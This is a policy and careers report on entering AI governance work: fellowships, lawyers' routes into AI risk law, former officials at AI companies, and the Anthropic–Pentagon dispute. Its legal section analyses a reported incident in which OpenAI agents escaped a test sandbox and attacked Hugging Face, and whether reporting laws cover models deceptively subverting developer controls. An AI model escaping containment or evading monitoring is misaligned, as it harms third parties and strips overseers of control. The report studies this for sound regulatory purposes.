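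Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors hold a range of views and that host offices direct the fellows' work. It says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Nine congressional placements were in Republican offices and six were in Democratic ones.

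The article doesn't establish that the fellow influenced the bill. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked, and a senator who already wanted tighter controls might take on a fellow who understands chips and also write a bill about them. But Horizon's reply doesn't fully answer the charge. A funder can affect policy without giving instructions, by paying for more staff who think AI is important. An office with a free AI specialist will probably do more on AI than one without, whatever the specialist believes.

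TechCongress makes fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, but it covers the finances of the fellow and her family, not the interests of the programme's donors, which are what worry the critics. The Examiner wrongly says that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets non-profits pay fellows in Congress. The relevant assignments under the act are to executive agencies, so reforming it would not affect the congressional fellowships that drew the complaint.

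Horizon's funding has since become more varied, at least according to tax filings. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles those filings, records $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest was Good Ventures, another foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, with $11.8 million, or 39% of the total. Another $14 million, or 47%, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage money for other donors, whom the filings don't name, so readers cannot tell whether that 47% came from many independent people or from a few who know one another well.

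Some of the programmes also fund others. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* lists Horizon grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. A congressional office that chose a TechCongress fellow to avoid Horizon's donors might therefore not avoid them entirely.

Horizon could answer much of the criticism by publishing each placement's host, dates and donors, and the main bills or rules the fellow worked on. The government can also run fellowships itself. GSA's *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI* describes a programme that had recruited more than 250 technologists and innovators for over 50 agencies since 2012. The programme avoids private donors but depends on whichever administration is in office.

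### What placement and retention rates show

Horizon says that nearly 100% of its fellows find a host, and TechCongress says that all 95 of its fellows have. These rates mainly show that the programmes choose people whom offices want, and that offices will accept staff they don't have to pay for. The same offices might not have paid even half of a fellow's salary.

A fellowship programme can also place every fellow and still recruit fewer than it planned. TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* gives a target of 20 fellows for 2026, but 15 took up posts. The organisation may have had too few good applicants or too little money, or lost people before they started. None of these would lower the share of fellows who found a host.

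Retention is better evidence, because after the fellowship someone else usually has to pay the fellow's salary. Over 90% of Horizon's alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy or government. TechCongress reports that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks and other civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs with more policy work. Its retention rate is therefore about 33% if only government jobs count, and close to 100% if all three groups do. Horizon's definition falls between these two, since it includes policy jobs outside government. Some of the think tanks that offer those jobs may depend on the same donors as Horizon.

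Counts of people also vary with the definition. Longterm Wiki's entry *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that Horizon had placed 150 fellows by December 2025, but the Horizon review it quotes counted everyone whom any Horizon programme had helped into technology policy. In its 2027 call, Horizon describes a community of more than 100 other fellows and alumni.

None of these rates shows how senior professionals in particular do after a fellowship. Horizon's senior level has no graduates yet, and TechCongress doesn't separate its mid-career fellows from its younger ones. Senior people could do better than younger fellows because employers already know of them, or worse because fewer jobs suit them and they won't take a junior one. TechCongress also judges its fellows' success more by what they learn than by what they get done, and notes that fellows rarely get legislation passed.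 An employer that wants to influence a particular decision would need a stricter test of success.

Horizon could start collecting better evidence with its first senior cohort. Besides following the applicants it narrowly rejected, Horizon could ask each host office whether it offered its fellow a job paid from the office's own budget. An office that pays $150,000 to keep a fellow after a free year almost certainly found the fellow useful.

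## How lawyers and legal scholars move into AI risk work

Some AI governance fellowships are specifically for lawyers, but many lawyers can enter the field without one. Several states now have laws on frontier AI, and agencies, companies and courts need lawyers to interpret these laws. Much of the work involves a few recurring legal questions, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised several of those questions.

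### Which questions are legal ones

Government lawyers have to work out what an agency may do under existing statutes. A president can give orders to agencies but generally needs a statute to impose duties on companies, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the 2026 federal executive order on frontier models set up only a voluntary regime. Officials who want to compel a company therefore often look for an older law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance (roughly, an unreasonable danger to the community) and broke a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to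 single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

Lawyers also advise on who must pay for harm. Hugging Face could in principle claim compensation under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. It would usually have to prove negligence, meaning that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have. Negligence is hard to prove when few companies have run such tests.

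A third question is whether federal law displaces, or "pre-empts", state law. New York's legislators prepared for future federal rules when they amended the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. A state office may let companies report incidents under federal rules instead of the state's, if the federal rules are at least about as strict, but the companies must send the state a copy. This provision would not protect the state's rules if Congress banned them.

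Legislators need lawyers to turn safety aims into enforceable duties. As first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor then negotiated a final version that drops this ban and instead requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

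Once a company is legally required to follow its own framework, loose wording in it can cause a legal dispute. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's frontier AI law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said that it had complied and that some language in its framework was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026).

Finally, a contract between a government and an AI company can require things that no statute does, if the company agrees. A testing agreement could specify which version of a model testers receive, how long before release they receive it, and who may see the results. A lawyer would also ask what happens if the company releases the model early, because the promise to wait may be worth little if the agreement provides no remedy. A government buying the model has more leverage because it can refuse to pay.

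### One clause from two points of view

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and all three define the term identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), applies the definition to the Hugging Face attack.

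The definition covers four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that these do not apply to the attack. To count as the remaining kind, an incident has to meet all of these conditions:

1. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer.
2. It does this to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.
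4. The manner in which it does so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A lawyer would immediately notice that the company has a duty to report only if every condition is met. She would also read the California law's exception for evaluations narrowly. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably does not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says instead that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

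They think the condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. "Catastrophic risk" is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The attack caused limited financial loss and no injuries. A lawyer for the state could answer that those kinds include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The lawyer could also argue that the clause requires evidence of greater risk rather than the harm itself. California did not take this view. According to Mission Local, an official from the governor's emergency services office told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

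The lawyer would then check how the clause works with the rest of the statute. Under the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour deadline can start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by postponing a formal finding. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the clause on fines covers only those with annual revenue above $500 million. The report has to contain little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Officials would therefore learn little from it, which an engineer who had campaigned for mandatory reporting might not notice.

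An engineer would see different problems. Breaking out of a test environment through an unknown software flaw is not necessarily deceptive. To check whether the agents deceived OpenAI, she would look in the logs for deleted records or disguised traffic. She would know that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect what produced its behaviour, whereas a lawyer might read it like a confession. She might ask whether a training run counts as an "evaluation", since developers can use the same environment for both.

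She would also spot a gap in the Act's coverage. The final version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The first version also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs, a method called distillation. A lawyer comparing the versions would see that the final one dropped this provision, but might not know how capable a distilled model can be.

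Arnold and Llerena would make companies report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure. OpenAI has proposed its own amendment. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's suggestion that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would not require proof of deception, but a duty to monitor would not by itself require companies to report what they find, and this one would not cover an escape that stayed on the developer's own network. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models getting round internal controls.

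### Routes into the field

LawAI offers the widest range of programmes for lawyers.

| Programme | Who it is for | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawAI Summer Institute | US lawyers, law students and academics | 15–18 July in 2026 | Travel, accommodation and meals |
| LawAI Summer Fellowship (US) | People with US legal study or comparable professional experience | 10 weeks | $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 for relocation |
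| LawAI Research Scholar | Researchers and practitioners | 1 year | $100,000–$121,000, or $120,000–$154,000 at the senior level |
| LawAI Academic Fellowship | Aspiring US law professors | 2 years, possibly 3 | $130,000 a year |
| University of Alabama AI Risk Governance Fellow | A junior legal scholar | 1 year, renewable | Not listed here |

LawAI's *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026* was planned for about 90 people and suits a lawyer who wants to learn about the field before changing jobs. The US Summer Fellowship accepts professionals at various career stages and does not require experience in AI research, but LawAI expects fellows to work full-time from 14 June to 20 August 2027, and few practising lawyers can easily take ten weeks off. The application deadline is 29 January, and the call doesn't give the number of places. Past fellows have gone to the Commerce Department, AI companies,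 universities and think tanks, but there is no figure for how many, so a new applicant can't tell much about their own chances from this.

Most tracks in LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships* require legal training, but the "Legal Frontiers" track accepts people from fields such as computer science and history. A separate track covers EU law and pays £1,000 a week. LawAI says past fellows have gone to places including the EU AI Office and the British AI institute.

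LawAI's one-year Research Scholar posts are probably the best match for an experienced recruit. LawAI can be flexible on salary for exceptional candidates, such as those who have spent more than a decade working in federal agencies, advising members of Congress or drafting model legislation.

Law schools mostly offer a route into teaching. University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Risk Governance Fellow* advertises a post in the AI Studies Initiative, led by Yonathan Arbel, for a junior scholar who wants a permanent academic job. LawAI's Academic Fellowship is also meant for people seeking academic careers. Fellows spend most of their time writing law journal articles, so neither post would suit a government lawyer who wants to influence a bill next year.

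Lawyers can also work for the bodies that write and enforce these laws. New York must set up an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, to implement the RAISE Act from January 2027. Someone who has written rules for banks might fit well there. Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors to check their compliance from January 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini, so someone will have to decide what counts as a sufficient audit.

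A legislative drafter needs to know which words can be cut from a bill without making it useless. California state senator Scott Wiener wrote two frontier AI bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second, SB 53, after Wiener softened it. Wiener told KQED that the law was still strong but the work was not done.

A lawyer on a company's legal team may have 72 hours to decide whether the company must report an incident. She also has to check that public statements about safety are accurate and decide what the company may redact. She may be the only lawyer who sees the logs before the deadline.

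Litigators can use the courts to obtain internal documents that a company would not have to include in an incident report. Bonta's office says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents, and OpenAI may have to hand over records about the others if the case goes ahead. But lawsuits are slow, and the two sides may settle before a judge rules on what safe testing requires.

### Two lawyers who changed field

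Gabriel Weil was working mainly on climate change law when he began writing about AI, according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). According to Harvard College, he is now a professor at Touro University's law school and a non-resident fellow at LawAI, and regularly advises legislators.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil points out that nobody could pay compensation after a true catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to prevent one. He proposes adding punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a company was also risking a catastrophe.

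As an example with invented figures, suppose a careless way of testing a model creates a 1% chance of an accident costing $100 million and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost is $1 million for the accident and $10 million for the catastrophe. A company that expects to pay only for the accident has no financial reason to spend $5 million on a safer method. If a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages after the accident, the company's expected bill rises by $10 million to $11 million, so the safer method is worth buying.

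Weil would also apply strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, and require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he acknowledges that his proposals are controversial, but says most objections come from people who doubt either that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that the proposals are politically feasible.

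The main objection from people who share Weil's concern is that tort law can play only a limited role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think it should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem. His answer is strongest where regulators don't know which precautions to require, because a company that expects to pay for the danger it creates has a reason to find them itself. But a court would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, about which experts disagree enormously. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in the example they are exactly ten times. The proposal depends, too, on someone suing after the smaller accident.

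Liability could also reward the wrong precautions. Suppose a $2 million monitoring tool would prevent the smaller accident but leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged. The company would buy it and avoid the full $11 million in liability, while the public still faced the $10 million risk. Weil concedes that companies might eliminate warning shots this way. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. This limit is sensible, but a court would need technical evidence to apply it, and engineers do not yet have that evidence for many AI risks.

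Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, taught administrative law before he became a judge. After Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill in 2024, Cuéllar co-led a group that advised California on frontier AI. In 2025 the group recommended more disclosure by companies, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, partly to give officials better evidence for later rules. SB 53 includes versions of all three. Officials still learn mainly what companies choose or are forced to tell them, and SB 53 did not force OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. That is a reason to lower the threshold for reporting incidents rather than abandon the requirement.

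### What lawyers tend to lack

Lawyers are trained to find an earlier case that resembles the new one, but there may be none that fits AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, for which the law imposes strict liability. The comparison helps explain who should pay for an accident, but it is less helpful for deciding which models are dangerous. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, whereas a blaster knows roughly how far the rubble can fly.

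Criminal law fits even less well. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had attacked Hugging Face in this way, it would likely have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act generally applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to do so, and prosecutors cannot charge a model. New York's drafters dealt with a similar difficulty by defining catastrophic risk to include some conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human did it.

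A lawyer may also draft a duty that no available test can verify, such as the ban on creating an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Tests cannot prove that a model has no dangerous abilities. Courts often apply words like "unreasonable", but usually after an accident, with evidence about what went wrong. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know beforehand what would count as enough testing.

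A duty to follow a published framework is easier to check, but a company can comply by following a weak one. Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear mechanism for verifying compliance, whereas Illinois will use annual audits. Those audits compare a developer's conduct with its own protocols, so an auditor could approve a company whose protocols omit the most important test.

An employer can check for both weaknesses by giving a candidate a draft legal duty and asking what evidence would prove a breach. A good candidate will ask an engineer which measurements exist before rewriting the duty. A candidate who only tightens the wording will need technical help.

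### Pay, debt and clients

The largest American law firms paid new graduates about $225,000 a year in 2025, more than twice the bottom of the Research Scholar range. Debt makes the lower salary harder to accept. A lawyer who repays $150,000 over ten years at 8% interest pays about $21,800 a year, which is almost 22% of a $100,000 salary before tax but less than 10% of a $225,000 one. A federal programme forgives some student loans after ten years of payments by people who work for the government or qualifying non-profits. Whether a fellow can use it depends on whether the employer qualifies and whether the fellow counts as an employee. Federal government lawyers may take little or no pay cut by moving.

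Lawyers also have duties to clients that other recruits don't have. A lawyer who advised OpenAI on its testing generally can't later help California sue over the same tests unless OpenAI consents, and she has to keep its confidences even after she leaves her firm. If she is still at the firm, its partners may not let her help draft a bill that an important client opposes. Former government lawyers must follow further ethics rules. An employer should therefore ask for a list of past clients and subjects, as far as the candidate may disclose them, before it decides what work she will do. If the job is to challenge AI companies in court, a candidate who has represented them for ten years may know the subject best but be barred from the most important cases.

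Think tanks can also have conflicts of interest. LawAI advises companies as well as governments and non-profits, and philanthropic donors fund its Academic Fellowship. LawAI promises that outside funders will not influence the choice of fellows or their research, and that fellows can publish without its approval and need not do any consulting. It also discloses that some employees who have donated to it may influence hiring. The promises cover academic fellows, so a lawyer applying for another post would need to ask which of them would apply to her.

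## Former officials at AI companies

A former official can join an AI company as a director, an outside adviser or an employee. Directors vote on the company's biggest decisions and can usually dismiss its chief executive, while advisers can only make recommendations. Depending on the job, an employee may have a lot of power over some decisions and none over others.

### Directors, advisers and employees

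OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board in June 2024, four months after he stepped down as head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. He joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the full board. Someone with his background knows how a foreign government might try to steal a model, and as a director he can ask questions that managers can't easily ignore. But the other directors can outvote him, and most of what he learns about OpenAI comes from the managers he oversees.

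Anthropic made a comparable appointment in February 2026, when Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined its board. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* notes that the company had been lobbying more in Washington and had publicly fallen out with the White House in October 2025.

Anthropic also has a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, announced in August 2025 with 11 members (Anthropic, 2025). They included two former senators, one from each party, a former acting secretary of defense, a former deputy director of the CIA, and two people who had run the agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons. Its task is to find uses of AI that strengthen the United States and its allies, build partnerships with government and help develop industry standards. The announcement does not mention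 giving the council a vote or veto, or requiring Anthropic to respond to its advice.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interprets the council as a way to win a place in a lucrative market. That is plausible, since Anthropic's announcement of the council also advertises a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. But former heads of a nuclear weapons agency can also help a company test whether its models reveal weapons secrets.

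One council member, Richard Fontaine, has more formal power than the rest because he also sits on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. He is chief executive of CNAS, the think tank that published *Off Target*. His role at Anthropic is relevant to readers of CNAS's advice on military AI because the company sells AI to governments.

Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) reports that he leads a new team, Strategic Futures, which studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs and how AI companies fit in with governments and society. He reports to the chief strategy officer and keeps a post at a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. OpenAI wants him to "pressure-test" its thinking, so he can tell his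 superiors that a plan is reckless, but nothing in the reported job description lets him stop it. A much less famous employee who must confirm that safeguards are ready before a release may have more power over it.

### The count of 98

The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, has counted 98 former senior Biden officials at AI-industry companies. According to *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), the group's staff searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. They judged seniority from job titles and duties, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records.

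The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta, out of a total that had passed 100. More than half of the total worked elsewhere. The project defines the AI industry broadly, including chipmakers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients, and holding companies and venture capital firms that invest heavily in AI. The former officials' jobs also vary. One of the nine at Meta manages a child safety project, while Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government.

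The count of 98 people is hard to interpret because it comes without equivalent figures for banks and law firms, or for officials who left earlier administrations. The United States has roughly 4,000 political appointees at a time, so 98 would be about 2.5% of senior appointees if all 4,000 counted as senior, and about 10% if only 1,000 did. The project also acknowledges that civil service cuts pushed out some people who had planned to stay.

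The project wants a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. That aim explains why it looked for Democrats who might return to power, but doesn't make its count wrong. The tracker leaves out former Trump officials such as Ball, Liddell and three members of Anthropic's council, though the project has profiled Ball separately. The figure of 98 therefore can't show whether AI companies prefer one party's officials.

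### What companies gain and what the public may lose

The best argument for hiring former officials is that those with security experience can help a company protect its models from theft and misuse. Dave Luber, a member of Anthropic's council, spent 38 years as a civil servant working on cyber operations and threats from other states. Former officials can also help a company and an agency agree on a classified test, because they understand what each side can share.

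A former official may also object to things that her new colleagues take for granted. Ball has often criticised both AI companies and the government, which makes him a more credible internal critic than a loyal lobbyist. However, OpenAI chose him and pays him. Public criticism of OpenAI as sharp as what he wrote before he joined would be one sign that he has kept his independence.

Critics worry most about lobbying. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to the Revolving Door Project. These sums may not include the salary of a former official who isn't a registered lobbyist but still has access to former colleagues in government.

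Officials may also treat a company gently because they hope to work there. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), joined Anthropic in March 2025. Paul Christiano, who led the institute's AI safety work, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). Neither move shows that the person favoured a company while in government. But their former colleagues can see that government work can lead to a position at an AI company, and an official hoping for one might write a more lenient test report. She might impress a future employer more, though, by finding a serious flaw in its model.

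Christiano still advises the Commerce Department on technical matters, but has agreed to stay out of government work related to OpenAI, including evaluations of its models. This addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but the reported terms don't include OpenAI's competitors, and an unfavorable evaluation of a rival's model could benefit OpenAI. The government also loses his help in testing models from one of the most important developers, which matters for a body as small as CAISI. Financial News reports similar concerns about talent leaving public bodies, but also acknowledges that his appointment could make OpenAI safer.

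People on opposite sides of the argument accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. The Revolving Door Project thinks companies hire former officials to get weaker rules and lucrative contracts. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*) and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. On this view, a large company may want strict rules because it can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't.

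The job moves people make before they join a company can raise the same suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, while at the White House, used an IPA assignment to bring in Ben Buchanan, and that both had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Buchanan worked on AI policy there and later became an adviser to Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast. The Examiner points out that Anthropic supported policies the staff had pushed for. But an official and a company can support the same rule because both think it's a good one. Better evidence of capture would be a draft rule that was changed in Anthropic's favor, against the advice of neutral experts, after private contact with the company.

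### Separating expertise from access

Companies usually pay former officials for both their expertise and their contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) helps separate the two by looking at former Senate staff who had become lobbyists. When the senator a lobbyist had worked for left office, the revenue that lobbyist generated fell by 24%. The lobbyist still had the same expertise, so the drop is good evidence that clients were paying for access. The remaining 76% could reflect expertise or other contacts. The study measured what clients paid, so it doesn't show whether the access changed policy.

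A similar study of AI companies could track the former officials they employ through a change of administration. It would need records of the officials' meetings and requests, which companies rarely publish.

Expertise is easier to test on tasks where contacts don't help. A company could give the same description of its security arrangements to five former counter-espionage officers and five of its own engineers, and ask each to list the weaknesses. Outside specialists who did not know who wrote which list would then check how many of the weaknesses were real. If the officers found serious problems that the engineers had missed, the company would have a good reason to hire them even if they had no useful contacts in government.

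To test whether officials go easy on future employers, a researcher could compare evaluations led by people who later joined an AI company with similar ones led by colleagues who stayed. CAISI has completed only a few dozen evaluations, so even a fairly large bias might not show up.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic got into a dispute with the Pentagon in which well-connected former officials might have been expected to help. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials also cited the use of Claude in the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, as a cause of the tension.

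On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him that no company would dictate how the Pentagon makes operational decisions (Axios, *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). A senior official told Semafor that if Anthropic refused, Hegseth would use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply and would label it a "supply chain risk" (*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). That label allows the government to keep a company's products out of military contracts.

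Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the label, which the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the talks collapsing.

Little is known about what Anthropic's advisers did. The former official with the clearest role was Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, who had worked on Obama's National Security Council. She attended the meeting on 24 February and later disputed the government's version of the negotiations in a sworn statement to the court, according to AIChief. In late March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei thought the two sides had come very close to a deal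 and were pressing both to resume talks. It suggested Brad Gerstner, an investor who advises Amodei, as a possible go-between and did not mention the advisory council. Council members may have worked privately, or Anthropic may not have asked them to.

Former officials did help Anthropic in public. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials among those who backed the company in court. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, signed a letter against the designation, according to Gizmodo. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called the government's response "retribution", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026), though CNAS's chief executive is an Anthropic trustee. A company doesn't need to employ former officials to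 get this kind of support. Many of these supporters apparently cared more about how the government might treat other companies than about Anthropic.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts disagreed about whether the designations were lawful. In August, a judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the danger that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

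On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026) argued on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The designation was apparently still in force at the start of December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic was nevertheless one of six companies that met administration officials on 3 December to discuss a voluntary AI safety accord.

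Anthropic's experience suggests that access does not reliably protect companies. The company fared badly despite having former officials from both parties on its council and a new director from Trump's first administration, though it might have fared even worse without them. Some of its contacts may also have hurt it. In 2025, Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI, according to The Information. Anthropic nearly hired a Republican to run government relations that year, then called it off and promoted Heck. After the blacklisting, Sacks publicly pointed out that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic, MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports.

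Resentment of Biden officials can't be the whole explanation, because by August OpenAI employed more of them than Anthropic did. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those limits are as strict as the ones Anthropic wanted, OpenAI's better relations with the administration probably mattered a lot, but if they are looser, the disagreement over terms could explain most of the difference. Comparing OpenAI's contracts with Anthropic's last offer would help settle this.

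The dispute is even weaker evidence about expertise. A council member might have correctly warned Amodei that the Pentagon would retaliate, and Amodei might have refused its terms anyway because he thought the two limits mattered more than avoiding retaliation. An outsider couldn't distinguish that from a case in which nobody had warned him.

### Choosing between a company, a think tank and government

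| | AI company | Think tank | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Salary, often with shares | $72,000 to $200,000 in the three listings described earlier | Base pay of up to about $163,000 for an outside expert in 2025 |
| Direct power | Can change the company's products, tests and contracts | None | Can set rules or buy and test AI, within the agency's legal powers |
| Freedom to disagree in public | Usually limited | Usually the greatest | Usually limited |
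| Main risk | Influence depends on managers who can overrule her | Nobody acts on her work | A new administration reverses her work |

Shares can make a company job pay far more than the others, but their value is uncertain. Anthropic sold shares at $83 in November 2026. They closed at $97.17 on their first day and had fallen to about $87.63 early the next morning, according to Freedom Bunker. Shares worth $500,000 at the offer price would have been worth about $585,000 at the close and $528,000 the next morning, though employees often have to wait before they can sell.

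Shares also give a former official a financial stake in the advice she gives. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation cost it billions of dollars in business. An employee with shares who recommended refusing the Pentagon's terms would therefore have risked her own money. A company that wants honest advice on such contracts could pay the adviser entirely in cash.

Someone who wants to change how one company tests its next model will probably have the most influence inside that company, if her job gives her a say in the decision. Before accepting the job, she could ask for an example of a decision that someone in a similar job changed, and find out who can overrule her. If she loses an important argument, she can resign, but that may not change anything. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon, but OpenAI kept working with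 it.

Someone who wants rules that bind every company should usually prefer government, or a think tank if she also wants to criticise the government openly. She may be able to join a company later, but returning to government from a company could be harder, particularly for a Democrat if the Revolving Door Project gets its way. If a company wants her mainly for her contacts, then before she resigns she should find out which of them she may legally approach.

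## Legal limits on what former officials may do

US law seldom stops a former official from taking a job at a think tank or an AI company. It mostly limits whom she may contact on her new employer's behalf, and about what. The main rules are in the federal criminal code, in the chapter *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2018). Breaking them is punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation was wilful. A recruit should ask her agency's ethics office for written advice about a specific job before she resigns.

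### Looking for a job while in office

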